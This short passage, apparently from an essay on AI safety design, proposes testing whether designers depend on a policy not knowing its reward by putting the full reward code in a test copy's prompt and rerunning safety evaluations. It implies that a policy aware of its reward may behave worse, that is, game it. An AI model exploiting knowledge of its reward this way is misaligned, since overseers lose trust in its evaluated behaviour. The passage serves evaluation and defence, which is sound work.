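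Designers who keep a policy ignorant of its reward as one safeguard among several can test how well the others work without it. They could put the full reward code, including comments, in the prompt of a test copy and repeat their safety evaluations. If the copy behaves worse than the original, the designers have been relying on the policy's ignorance.
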